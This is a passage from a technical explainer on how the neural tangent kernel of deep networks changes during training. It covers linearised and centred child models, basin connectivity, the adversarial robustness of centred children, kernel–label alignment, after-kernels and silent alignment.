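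*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) froze the kernel at epoch 0, 5,000 or 10,000 and compared the closed-form solution with the trained network. Even the initial kernel worked well, which surprised the researchers because their previous study had found otherwise. The later kernels worked better because they included error patterns whose eigenvalues had been too small at the start. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), a kernel taken after 100 epochs already gave most of the improvement in the central prediction. Training up to epoch 5,000 mainly changed the estimated uncertainty in regions without data. How late to linearise can therefore depend on whether one wants the prediction or its uncertainty.

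Higher learning rates also keep the kernel changing. Networks often train at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature of the loss hovers around 2/η, with η the learning rate. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that training in this regime aligns the kernel more closely with the targets, and analysed the mechanism mathematically in a two-layer linear network.

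### Does a shared basin mean linear dynamics?

A basin here is a region of low loss in which straight lines between trained networks meet no barrier. Children that train linearly will share a basin, but sharing a basin does not show that they train linearly, even though the nonlinear advantage and the error barrier disappear together. With squared loss or cross-entropy, the loss of a linearised model is convex in its weights, so on a straight line between two solutions it never rises above the higher of the two ends. Two copies of the model that take plain gradient steps on the same batches also never move further apart, provided the learning rate is below the stability limit.

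But training can be nonlinear even when there is no barrier between the solutions. Suppose one child of the uvx network ends with both weights at 1.414, and another ends with u = 1.5 and v = 1.333. Both output 2 for the training input, and the network halfway between them outputs about 2.002, so there is almost no barrier. Yet the kernel roughly doubled as each child trained from u = v = 1.

Fort and colleagues' maps of the loss support a weaker connection. They plotted the test error on the plane through a parent and two of its children, for both the real network and its expansion. The expansion described the error approximately when the children shared a basin, but poorly when they were in different basins. The children still classified some test images differently, though less so the later they were spawned.

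In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied the sensitivity of training more precisely than the earlier spawning experiments, in which the children saw different random batches throughout their training. They made a single small change to the weights of one of two copies of a network, then trained both with identical data and randomness, so any later difference had to come from that change.

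Changing one weight of a ResNet-20 at initialisation was enough to create a large barrier between the trained copies. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not remove the barrier, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. After 0.5% of training (125 of 25,000 steps), the same small changes produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only very large changes, at 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

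The sensitivity near initialisation is strong evidence against linear dynamics there, because a linearised model would not amplify the change in this way. A simple unstable linear system doesn't fit the results either, because the gap between the copies would grow exponentially, and doubling the initial change would double the gap. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth, and the gaps followed nearly the same curve whatever the size of the initial change.

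The evidence is more ambiguous later in training. Stability kept increasing long after different batch orders stopped producing barriers. Networks were also more stable under random changes to their weights than under changes along the gradient of a training batch. The wide, shallow network was the most stable of those tested, which Kwok and colleagues tentatively attribute to its being closer to the infinite-width regime.

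Siblings can also share a basin when measured by loss but remain separated by curvature. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-20 siblings with the same data order up to epoch k and different orders afterwards. The loss barrier between siblings fell rapidly as k increased, but the curvature of the loss still rose in the middle of the line between them, even at values of k where the loss was already nearly flat. Di Carlo and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100.

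With squared loss, a linearised model has the same curvature everywhere, so a bump would be direct evidence of a changing Jacobian. Under cross-entropy, the curvature also depends on the predicted probabilities, so a bump is weaker evidence. The bump can still affect training, because the noise in SGD tends to push a network towards flatter regions. Di Carlo and colleagues observed this on curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks. The push was stronger with larger learning rates and smaller batches, and sometimes moved a network towards higher loss.

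The loss may also stay low along the line between siblings because the weight changes between them have little effect on the output. In *Flat oceans* (2026), Lanzillotta and Hofmann identified large regions around trained networks in which the outputs on a given dataset stay nearly constant. In one network with layers of 64 units, the weights could typically move about 300 times further along directions within these regions than along generic directions before the outputs changed noticeably. Siblings that differ mainly along such directions would have no barrier between them, even if the training that produced them was highly nonlinear.

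Lanzillotta and Hofmann also split the network's response to a weight change into three parts: the first-order response, the interactions between changes in different layers, and the effects of activation functions changing slope. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the interactions between layers made up most of the nonlinear response throughout training. Chizat and colleagues used the stability of activations as a sign of laziness, but this measure would not detect such interactions.

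## What does centring remove, and what does it reveal?

Centring subtracts the parent's output from the linearised child's, which removes the predictions the child would otherwise inherit. The child then starts at zero for every input and has to learn the task again from the labels, using the parent's tangent features. At random initialisation there are no learned predictions to remove, so centring mainly removes noise.

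### Starting from zero

The centred linear model is the linearised model without its constant term:

f_cen(x; w) = J_s(x)(w − w_s)

The parent's output f_s(x) doesn't depend on w, so dropping it doesn't change the tangent features or the kernel. The parent's training then affects the child only through those features.

One can also centre the real network by training f(x; w) − f(x; w_s), as Chizat and colleagues did to make VGG-11's output start at zero. The subtracted term is constant, so the Jacobian at w_s stays the same, and the centred linear model is the first-order expansion of the centred network around w_s. But the network's Jacobian changes as its weights move, so its kernel isn't fixed.

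Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, build the zero start into the network itself. Their antisymmetrical initialisation (ASI) makes two copies with the same initial weights and trains both, with the output

(f(x; w) − f(x; w')) / √2

The two copies' outputs cancel at the start of training. Their tangent features are J_s(x)/√2 and −J_s(x)/√2, so each contributes half of the original kernel and the total is K. The linearised doubled network therefore makes the same predictions throughout training as the centred linear model.

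A method that takes less computation pairs up only the units of the last hidden layer. Chizat and colleagues did this in networks with one hidden layer, where it just doubles the kernel. Zhang and colleagues show that in deeper networks, the last two layers' contributions to the kernel double while those of all earlier layers vanish, because a change in an earlier weight affects both units of a pair equally and their opposite outgoing weights cancel the effect. In deeper networks, then, the method makes the initial output zero but changes more than the kernel's scale.

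### The part that the kernel can't rebuild

With squared loss and an invertible K, ordinary linearised training ends at

f_s(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f_s(X))

The centred model starts at zero, so it ends at

K(x, X) K⁻¹ y

Subtracting the second from the first gives

d(x) = f_s(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f_s(X)

The last term is the kernel regression prediction when the targets are the parent's outputs on the training set. So d(x) is the part of the parent's function that kernel regression can't reproduce from those outputs. It doesn't depend on the labels and is zero at every training input, so the two children fit the training set equally well and differ only on new inputs.

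For example, a parent network with two neurons of the form a · max(0, v·x), one with a = 2, v = 1 and the other with a = 1, v = −1, outputs 2x for positive inputs and |x| for negative ones. If we train its ordinary linearised child and its centred child on the single example x = 1 with target 3, both learn 3x for positive x. The kernel between a positive and a negative input is zero, so training has no effect on negative inputs. There, the ordinary child still outputs |x|, while the centred child outputs zero.

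The formula assumes that training has converged. At an earlier time t, the difference is

f_s(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) f_s(X)

which starts as the parent's whole output and shrinks towards d(x). On the training inputs it equals e^(−Kt) f_s(X), so a centred child that stops early still lacks the parts of the parent's answer that lie in slow patterns.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same difference formula for other losses whose gradient is zero only where the outputs equal the targets. Under every such loss, gradient flow ends at the same point, the perfect fit closest to the starting weights, though it takes a different path. They tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four points, once with squared errors and once with fourth powers of the errors. The outputs from the two runs overlapped closely at all 500 test points.

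### Why cross-entropy is different

With squared loss, the outputs move in response to the remaining error y − f_s(X) − g(X), where g is the correction the child learns. The parent's output only shifts the targets from y to y − f_s(X). With cross-entropy, the outputs respond to y − p(f_s(X) + g(X)), where p is the softmax. Because the softmax is nonlinear, no change of targets can replace the parent's output inside it.

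Centring has a large effect on training. If a parent gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, its ordinary linearised child starts with an error of only 0.01 for that class and has little to learn from the example. A centred child with ten classes starts with a probability of 0.1 for each, so its error for the correct class is 0.9.

There is also no finite end point at which to compare the two children, unless the loss includes a penalty on distance from the starting weights. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* shows that the scores z on the training set then solve

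K (p(z) − y) + βz = β f_s(X)

where β is the strength of the penalty. For squared loss, z replaces p(z) and the equation is linear, so removing the parent's output shifts the solution by an amount that doesn't depend on the labels. With the softmax, the shift depends on the labels as well. (The paper also uses the word "centered", but for a different operation: subtracting the average score across classes from each class's score.)

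### The parent's function is still within reach

Centring subtracts the parent's output, but the centred model can still represent it. Suppose the network ends in a trainable linear layer, so that f_s(x) = A φ(x), where φ(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer and A holds the output weights. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are the activities φ(x). Changing only those weights, by an amount A, therefore adds A φ(x) to the centred model's output, which is the parent's function for every input. If the last layer also has biases, changing them by their own values restores their contribution in the same way.

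Why, then, is d(x) not always zero? The training data may not determine the whole move. Write v for the displacement that reproduces the parent, so that f_s(x) = J_s(x)v. If Pv is the part of v that gradient descent can reach by combining the training examples' tangent features, then

d(x) = J_s(x)(v − Pv)

In the two-neuron example, the centred child could recover |x| for negative inputs by moving the second neuron's output weight by 1, but training on its one positive example doesn't move that weight. More varied data determines more of v.

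A good centred score therefore shows that the parent's features and the labels are together enough to recover a good classifier, not that the kernel contains knowledge separate from the parent's last hidden layer.

The network uvx has two weights, u and v, which both equal 1 in the parent, and it is trained on one example with target 2 at x = 1. The centred linearised model's output at x = 1 is the sum of the two weights' displacements, so each weight must move by 1, compared with 0.5 in ordinary linearised training. Half of this movement rebuilds the parent's output, x, and the other half corrects its error. Centring the real network means training (uv − 1)x, which reaches the target when u = v = √3.

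| Movement of each weight | Parent's output kept | Parent's output removed |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised training | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full training | 0.414 | 0.732 |

All four trained models compute 2x, but centring increases the gap between linearised and full training from 0.086 to 0.268 because the weights have to move further. Centring also doubles the laziness criterion κ, from 0.5 to 1. Some of the lazy-training theorems require a zero initial output, but subtracting the output of a well-trained parent replaces a small initial error with one as large as the targets. Without a large output multiplier, this makes lazy training less likely.

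### Noise at random initialisation

An untrained network computes a random function unrelated to the task. Under the NTK scaling, this function doesn't shrink as the network widens, and part of it remains after training as d(x).

Zhang and colleagues calculate the cost. Suppose the kernel is fixed and the initial output averages zero over random initialisations. Let g be the trained centred model and f* the true function. The uncentred model ends at g + d, and its average squared error is

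E[(g + d − f*)²] = (g − f*)² + E[d²]

The cross term disappears because d also averages to zero. A random initial output therefore adds an error of E[d²] on average, and this error shrinks with more training data.

One experiment applied the difference formula to a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, fitted to ten points from a sine curve. The ordinary network's output fluctuated between the training points, and the formula predicted it accurately. With ASI, the fitted curve was flatter and the training loss fell much faster. To test whether the extra weights explained the speed, the experiment also included a network that was doubled without making the copies cancel. This network trained much more slowly than the ASI version.

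Results were similar for Boston house prices, with 400 training examples and 106 test examples: the formula predicted the ordinary network's outputs well, and ASI gave a much lower test error. However, both experiments used unusually large initial weights, ten times a common setting in the sine-curve experiment and five times in the house-price experiment. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights, multiplying every weight by ten makes the output about a thousand times larger, so there was far more noise to remove than usual. ASI also helped a more ordinary handwritten-digit classifier, trained with Adam and cross-entropy. Its training and test accuracy both passed 90% within one epoch.

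In their 2020 comparison of finite and infinite networks, Lee and colleagues centred both ordinary networks and their linearised versions. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after centring.

| Architecture and parameterisation | Ordinary network | Linearised network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard | 47.8% → 53.2% | 43.1% → 51.5% |
| Fully connected, NTK | 46.2% → 51.7% | 48.6% → 52.1% |
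| Convolutional, flattened, standard | 56.7% → 60.8% | 52.4% → 60.6% |
| Convolutional, flattened, NTK | 60.7% → 58.1% | 55.9% → 58.9% |

Before centring, the ordinary network beats its linearised version by four or five points in three of the four rows. After centring, the two are within two points of each other in every row. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from linearisation therefore came from the networks' random initial output, which hurt the linearised versions more. The last row is a partial exception, because centring also made the ordinary network worse. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because Lee and colleagues let the centred ordinary networks use higher learning rates.

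Centring raised the pooled convolutional network's accuracy by only about one point. Lee and colleagues note that in the infinite-width version of this architecture, little of the initial randomness remains after training on a large dataset. Averaging 64 linearised networks already removes most of this randomness, so centring them first changed the accuracy by only about 0.1 points with the NTK parameterisation.

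### Discarding a trained parent's output

A trained parent's output contains useful answers, so discarding it is less likely to help. Zhang and colleagues note that a well-chosen starting function could reduce the error.

Even so, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* that a trained network's output is redundant once its kernel is known. They compared two predictors that used the kernel of a fully trained network. One added a kernel fit of the network's remaining errors to the network's output, and the other fitted the kernel directly to the labels. The second was consistently more accurate. But a trained network has small errors on its own training set, so the first predictor had little to correct. The comparison was therefore nearly between the trained network itself and a new model built on its kernel. Long (2021), in *Properties of the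 After Kernel*, also discards the trained network's output and fits a new classifier.

### Accuracy under attack

Discarding the parent's output can change a model's behaviour far more than its ordinary accuracy suggests. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) used spawned children to find out how much of a network's resistance to these images comes from its kernel.

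In the main experiments, an attack could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit written ε = 4/255. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and pulls it back whenever it passes the limit. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked ones. Adversarial training is meant to improve robust accuracy by training the network to classify attacked versions of the training images correctly.

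The experiment had two stages:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for between 0 and 100 epochs, on either clean or attacked images. This is the parent.
2. Train a linearised child and a centred linear child for another 100 epochs, both on clean images.

Loo and colleagues used the parent at the end of the first stage as the "standard" network for comparison. They froze batch normalisation's running averages, because changing them would change the tangent features.

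Loo and colleagues also tracked the parent network's kernel on 500 training images. Under both clean and adversarial training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the final forms differed. Adversarial training spread the kernel's eigenvalues more evenly and made the kernels for individual classes less specialised to their own class's labels. When they switched a network from clean to adversarial training at epoch 50, its kernel changed again, though by much less than in the first epochs.

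**Parents trained on clean images.** The standard networks and their linearised children had almost no robust accuracy at any spawn epoch, apart from a small rise in the children around epochs 10 to 15. The centred children became more robust as the spawn epoch increased, until the kernel's movement slowed, even though neither they nor their parents had trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the centred child spawned at epoch 100 had a clean accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 41%, though the robust accuracy varied widely across the three runs. On CIFAR-100, the centred child spawned at the same epoch had a robust accuracy of 14%.

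A standard network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images reached 51.8% robust accuracy after 100 epochs. Its centred child reached 55.5%, although the child trained only on clean images. Spawning the child earlier worked better. At epoch 10, the parent's robust accuracy was 48.7% and the centred child's was 62.1%. The child's clean accuracy was also higher, at 81.7% compared with 78.3%.

### What the centred runs show about the kernel

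A centred child takes only the tangent features from its parent. When it trains on clean images and still resists attacks, the resistance can't come from the parent's predictions or from attacked images in the second stage. Loo and colleagues therefore attribute it to the kernel. As a control, a centred child that used the initial kernel of an untrained network had a clean accuracy of 34% and a robust accuracy of zero, so the robustness came from features that the parent had learned.

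The linearised and centred children of the same parent use the same features and training images, so the gap between them comes from whether the parent's output is kept. For parents trained on clean images, that output is evidently the source of the linearised child's weakness under attack. By a spawn time of about 30 epochs, the linearised child's correction was small compared with the parent's output, so the child mostly repeated its parent's predictions, including the mistakes under attack.

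Loo and colleagues point out that a vulnerable network can have a robust kernel because the network's output accumulates throughout training, including the early epochs, when the kernel was not yet robust. By the time the kernel has improved, the network has almost fitted the data and changes little.

Their transfer tests, which tried attacks designed against one model on the fully trained standard network, support this account. Attacks designed against centred children were much less effective on that network than attacks designed against linearised ones. With clean training, attacks on centred children transferred best when the children were spawned in about the first 15 epochs, and gradually less well when they were spawned later. The final network's weaknesses were therefore more like those of a model built on one of its early kernels than those of a model built on its final kernel.

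After 100 epochs, a centred child may not have fitted the slow error patterns, and this could also make it more robust. Comparing children at equal training loss would help separate this effect from the quality of the features.

### Does the kernel have to stay frozen?

Loo and colleagues also compared the centred linear model with the centred nonlinear one, f(x; w) − f(x; w_s). All the children in this test came from the parent that had 10 epochs of adversarial training, and they were then trained on clean images.

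| Child | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Kernel distance from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred linear | 81.7% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Centred nonlinear, learning rate 0.0001 | 82.1% | 45.0% | 0.014 |
| Centred nonlinear, learning rate 0.01 | 82.2% | 44.4% | 0.029 |

The three children have almost the same clean accuracy, but the linear child's robust accuracy is 17 points higher. The low learning rate should favour agreement between linearised and full training, but it did not close the gap. On clean images alone, the two kinds of training would have appeared to match.

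The kernel changed only slightly, by a distance of 0.014, which corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees between the two kernel matrices. So a kernel that looks nearly constant by this measure can still have changed in ways that matter under attack.

The batch normalisation averages mattered even more. When Loo and colleagues let them change, the centred linear child's clean accuracy fell to 31% and its robust accuracy to 19%.

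### Adversarial training on a fixed kernel

Finally, Loo and colleagues used attacked images in the second stage too, training centred linear children on three frozen kernels. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Child trained on clean images | Child trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.11% / 0.00% | 10.46% / 6.27% |
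| 100 epochs on clean images | 85.06% / 41.41% | 84.85% / 76.15% |
| 100 epochs on attacked images | 79.65% / 55.46% | 81.23% / 57.50% |

The highest robust accuracy, 76.1%, came from a kernel learned entirely on clean images. This was about 24 points higher than the network with standard adversarial training achieved, and clean accuracy was higher too. On CIFAR-100, the kernel learned on clean images again gave the most robust classifier.

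This shows that a fixed set of features can support a classifier that is both accurate and apparently robust, if the features come from a trained network. The initial kernel, which most theoretical work on the subject studies, could not learn the task from attacked images. Loo and colleagues are not sure why the kernel learned on clean images succeeds. They suggest that learning the broad structure of the task before the fine distinctions may help, or that adversarial training may be more stable when only the weights of a linear model change.

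The robust accuracies are less certain than the clean ones. A PGD attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD fails. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against linearised or centred ones, so some of the apparent robustness could come from a poor match between the attack and the model. At a larger perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, the centred child of an adversarially trained parent still had a robust accuracy of 49%, compared with 36% for the standard network. But this test used the same kind of attack, so it doesn't show whether the centred models would withstand one designed for them.

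## What has the kernel learned by the end of training?

By the end of training, the tangent kernel usually contains a good deal of information about the labels. Its leading eigenvectors have become more aligned with them, so a new linear model built on its features often predicts about as well as the network. The kernel also keeps improving as the network trains on more data, so a kernel taken from a network trained on one dataset size can't replace the network at every size.

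### How a kernel can carry information about labels

A linearised model fits an error pattern quickly if the pattern lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Kernel alignment measures how far the labels themselves do so:

A(K, y) = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

Here y is the list of labels, and ‖K‖ is the same norm as in the kernel distance. If the labels are +1 and −1, the matrix yyᵀ has 1 for each pair of examples in the same class and −1 for each pair in different classes. The alignment is 1 minus the kernel distance between K and this matrix, so it also doesn't depend on the kernel's overall scale.

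We can compare three kernels on four photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, with labels y = (1, 1, −1, −1). The identity matrix I treats the photographs as unrelated. The kernel I + yyᵀ groups them by class. The kernel I + zzᵀ, with z = (1, −1, 1, −1), groups them by an irrelevant feature, such as whether the background is light or dark. We can see how alignment affects predictions by hiding the fourth photograph's label and fitting kernel regression to the other three.

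| Kernel | Alignment with the labels | Prediction for the fourth photograph (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grouped by class | 0.94 | −0.75 |
| Grouped by background | 0.19 | +0.25 |

In the kernel grouped by class, the label vector is the leading eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 5, while the others have eigenvalues of 1. The kernel grouped by background misclassifies the fourth photograph because the only photograph with a matching background shows a cat.

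The example assumes that the second kernel groups the fourth photograph correctly without using its label. A trained kernel helps with new images only if the grouping it learned from the training set extends to them.

### Alignment in image classifiers

Baratin, George and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, tracked the kernel of VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, during training on CIFAR-10. They computed it on batches of 100 images with ten outputs each, which gives 1,000 eigenvalues. Their version of alignment first subtracts the average tangent feature, which differs from subtracting the parent's output.

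Alignment with the labels rose throughout training and passed 0.5 for the kernels of several intermediate layers. By the time the network classified all its training images correctly, the average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold. The largest eigenvalues had grown fastest, and the top 40 came to account for over 70% of the sum of all eigenvalues.

Baratin and colleagues summarise this unevenness as an effective rank, roughly the number of eigenvalues that matter. To compute it, they divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiate it. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4, while the eigenvalues 5, 1, 1 and 1 of the kernel grouped by class give about 2.9. In VGG-19, the effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its initial value early in training.

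Baratin and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. The kernel then aligned much better with the correct labels of test images than with the partly random labels of the training images. Its effective rank on the training images stayed low while test accuracy was improving and rose again once the network began to overfit. In another test, they added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary ones. Alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits. The kernel therefore seems to align with patterns that many examples share before it adapts to individual exceptions.

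Higher learning rates strengthen the effect. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* measures the share of the labels along each kernel eigenvector u_k as (y·u_k)² / ‖y‖², and these shares add up to 1. In one experiment, a four-layer fully connected network was trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Runs at different learning rates stopped at roughly the same training loss, so a better fit can't explain their differences. At higher rates, the leading eigenvectors had larger shares. Most of the gain came while the largest curvature of the loss was falling. In one run, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step during those periods, compared with at most 0.0003 per step while the curvature was rising.

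### The kernel turns mostly in one direction

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that in two-class problems the kernel aligns with the labels mostly by strengthening a single pattern rather than by reorganising all its eigenvectors.

The researchers first trained LeNet to separate five of CIFAR-10's classes from the other five. The share of the label vector lying in the span of the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors grew substantially. They then gave the images artificial labels, using the sign of the initial kernel's 500th eigenvector, a pattern with no obvious meaning to a person. After 100 epochs, the kernel's alignment with this pattern had grown far more than its alignment with any of the other 999 leading patterns. All the alignments rose because the measure doesn't divide by the kernel's size, but the others kept roughly the same proportions to one another.

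A theoretical result from 2026 describes how one step of training can do this. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, consider a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on the input only through its component along one direction, w*. They study the kernel formed by the activities of the hidden units, which is one part of the tangent kernel. After a single large gradient step on the first layer, the new kernel k₁ is approximately the old kernel k₀ applied to stretched inputs:

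k₁(x, x') = k₀(Γ^(1/2) x, Γ^(1/2) x'), with Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ

The step multiplies the component of each input along w* by √(A + B) and every other component by √A, where B grows with the step size. With ReLU units, this stretch also mixes some of the leading eigenvectors, so the step does more than strengthen one existing pattern in the kernel.

When the kernel aligns with the training labels, fitting speeds up but predictions don't always improve. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on labels from the 400th eigenvector, then trained linear models on the same labels with the network's initial and final kernels. The final-kernel model fitted the training data much faster, but its test accuracy was much lower than the initial-kernel model's and close to the network's. Within a few epochs, the kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that didn't carry over to new images.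 With the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the same process greatly improved the test accuracy of some networks. High alignment on the training set is therefore weak evidence of a good kernel. A better test is to train a new model with the kernel and measure its error on new data.

### Fitting a new classifier to the after-kernel

Long introduced the term "after-kernel" for the tangent kernel computed from the weights at the end of training, and tested it with a maximum-margin classifier, the linear classifier that separates the two classes in the space of tangent features with the widest possible gap. Long chose this classifier because, under certain conditions, training a network to convergence leads to the maximum-margin classifier for its own after-kernel.

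The tasks were to tell 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Long used a fully connected network and a small VGG-like convolutional network, each with about 100,000 weights, and averaged every result over ten runs. The after-kernel was much better than the initial kernel for the fully connected network on digits and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already fairly good, so the after-kernel had less room to improve on it.

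For much of training, the new classifier had a considerably lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, but the network eventually caught up. Long describes this as learning the kernel first and the classifier afterwards, which fits the early burst of kernel change seen in the spawning experiments. In one set of runs on 3s and 8s, however, the maximum-margin classifier still had a lower test error than the network when the network's training error was almost zero, so the network had not become the maximum-margin classifier for its kernel.

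Long also tested what the tangent features respond to by swapping the top-left and bottom-right quarters of images, which disrupts their layout but leaves most of their local texture intact. In the convolutional networks, the swap changed the features more after training than before, which suggests that the features had come to depend more on layout. Adding shifted and rotated images to the training set improved the networks' accuracy but tended not to make the features more stable under shifts and rotations.

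More recent studies have found that the after-kernel works well outside image classification. Schwab and colleagues compared models on 121 small classification datasets. The networks averaged 79.4% accuracy and their after-kernels 85.1%. They also adjusted the weights to improve the kernel directly, using an estimate of its error on new data computed from the training set. This gave 85.5%, so ordinary training had already produced a kernel almost as good as one optimised for the purpose. But they reported the kernels' best test accuracy over a range of settings, which inflates the kernels' scores. Kernel methods also need a lot of computation on large datasets.

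In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) trained a network to predict, from chemical composition alone, the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Regression with the trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
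| Regression with the untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel comes within about 6% of the network on both measures. The untrained kernel has a higher mean error than predicting zero for every material would, so better tuning might narrow the gap between the two kernels.

A map with two coordinates retains 92% of the variation in the trained tangent features. Distances between features also reflect more than the temperatures used as labels. One of the closer neighbours of CeCoIn₅ is YbRh₂Si₂, which shares none of its elements. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were unusually massive, and the training data didn't include this property. Kaplan and colleagues chose this pair as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often such matches occur.

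### More data produces a better kernel

If a network's after-kernel captures what the network learned, it might be enough to train the network once and reuse the kernel for every later fit. Vyas and colleagues tested this on their task of telling dogs from horses. They took a kernel from a convolutional network trained on m images and fitted it to n images, leaving out the network's own output.

When m and n were equal, the kernel's test error was very close to the network's at every dataset size tested. Fitting the kernel to n fresh images gave similar results, so the match didn't depend on using the same images twice. On this evidence, turning the initial kernel into the after-kernel and then fitting a linear model with it accounts for the network's accuracy.

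To isolate the first step, Vyas and colleagues kept n at 500 and raised m from 500 to 1,024,000. The test error kept falling, and since the final fit always used the same number of labels, the improvement came from the kernel. They then froze the kernel and increased n. The table gives the exponent b of the power law n^(−b) for each model's test error.

| Model | Exponent b | Fall in error when n doubles |
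|---|---|---|
| Network, trained anew at each n | 0.307 | 19% |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 12% |
| After-kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 6.9% |
| After-kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 6.5% |

The two after-kernels can still be good kernels despite their small exponents. The one from 64,000 images had a lower error than the one from 16,000, even though its exponent was slightly smaller. Much of the learning from labels had probably already happened when these kernels were formed, leaving less for the final fit to add. A network uses each new example both to improve its features and to fit a classifier to them, whereas a frozen kernel can use it only for the fit, which is why a frozen kernel can match the network at one dataset size and fall behind at larger ones.

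### Silent alignment

It is not obvious why the after-kernel should predict the network's outputs at all. In full training with squared loss, the output for an input x follows

df_t(x)/dt = K_t(x, X) (y − f_t(X))

so the final function depends on every kernel along the way, not just the last. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, identified a case in which only the last kernel matters.

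Suppose the kernel finishes turning while the outputs are still close to zero, and afterwards changes only in size, so that K_t = g(t) K_∞ for some growing number g(t). The factor g(t) speeds up training but doesn't change where it ends, because the size of the kernel cancels in the solution:

f_∞(x) ≈ K_∞(x, X) K_∞⁻¹ y

The trained network is then a kernel machine that uses the network's final kernel, which may be very different from the initial one. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment because the kernel changes direction before the loss falls noticeably.

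With small initial weights, the tangent features can change by a large fraction of their own small size without much effect on the loss. In a homogeneous network with L layers of weights, initial weights of scale σ give an output of size σ^L, which is tiny when σ is small. Large initial weights instead make training lazy.

The details are clearest in a two-layer linear network, f(x) = aᵀWx, whose target is s times the component of x along a unit vector β. The inputs are whitened, meaning that a linear transformation has made them vary equally in every direction. Early in training,

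da/dt ≈ sWβ and dW/dt ≈ s aβᵀ

The two layers reinforce each other along β, where the weights grow exponentially, while the other components of W barely change. The kernel soon becomes proportional to

xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x'

which is twice as strong along β as in any other direction. With L layers it is L times as strong. This turning takes a time of about 1/s, whatever the initial scale, but the loss starts to fall only at about (1/s) log(s/σ²). For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, those times are about 1 and 9. In deeper networks, both times grow at the same rate as σ shrinks, but in simulations the kernel still turned first.

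Atanasov and colleagues observed the same order of events in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The alignment settled around time 50, and the loss began to fall around time 300. Regression with the final kernel predicted the network's outputs on test images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. The final kernel's predictions also correlated strongly with those of a wide residual network, though that network was trained on only 100 whitened images.

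The argument fails for anisotropic data. Ordinary photographs, for example, are far from whitened because they vary much more in overall brightness than in fine detail. The early gradient depends on how much the inputs vary as well as on the target, so the first layer initially grows along Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the inputs' covariance matrix. Suppose that two input directions have variances of 9 and 1 and the target depends equally on both. The kernel first turns towards (9, 1), about 39 degrees away from the correct direction, (1, 1). It turns back as the network fits the weaker direction, but by then the loss is already falling. Different parts of the function are therefore learned with different kernels, and in a nonlinear network there may be no single kernel that reproduces the result.

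Atanasov and colleagues tested this by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. The closer the images were to fully whitened, the better the final kernel predicted the network's outputs. Even with unwhitened images, the final kernel predicted them much better than the initial kernel did.

The kernel can also change direction long after the network has fitted its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalise only after fitting its training examples. A network with one hidden layer learned to add numbers modulo 97, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. Wave-like patterns across the 97 possible answers grew stronger in the kernel between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. These patterns are relevant to the task. *Feature Identification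 via the Empirical NTK* (2025), which compares the kernel's leading eigenvectors with a network's known features, describes a network that solves modular addition by combining cosine waves.

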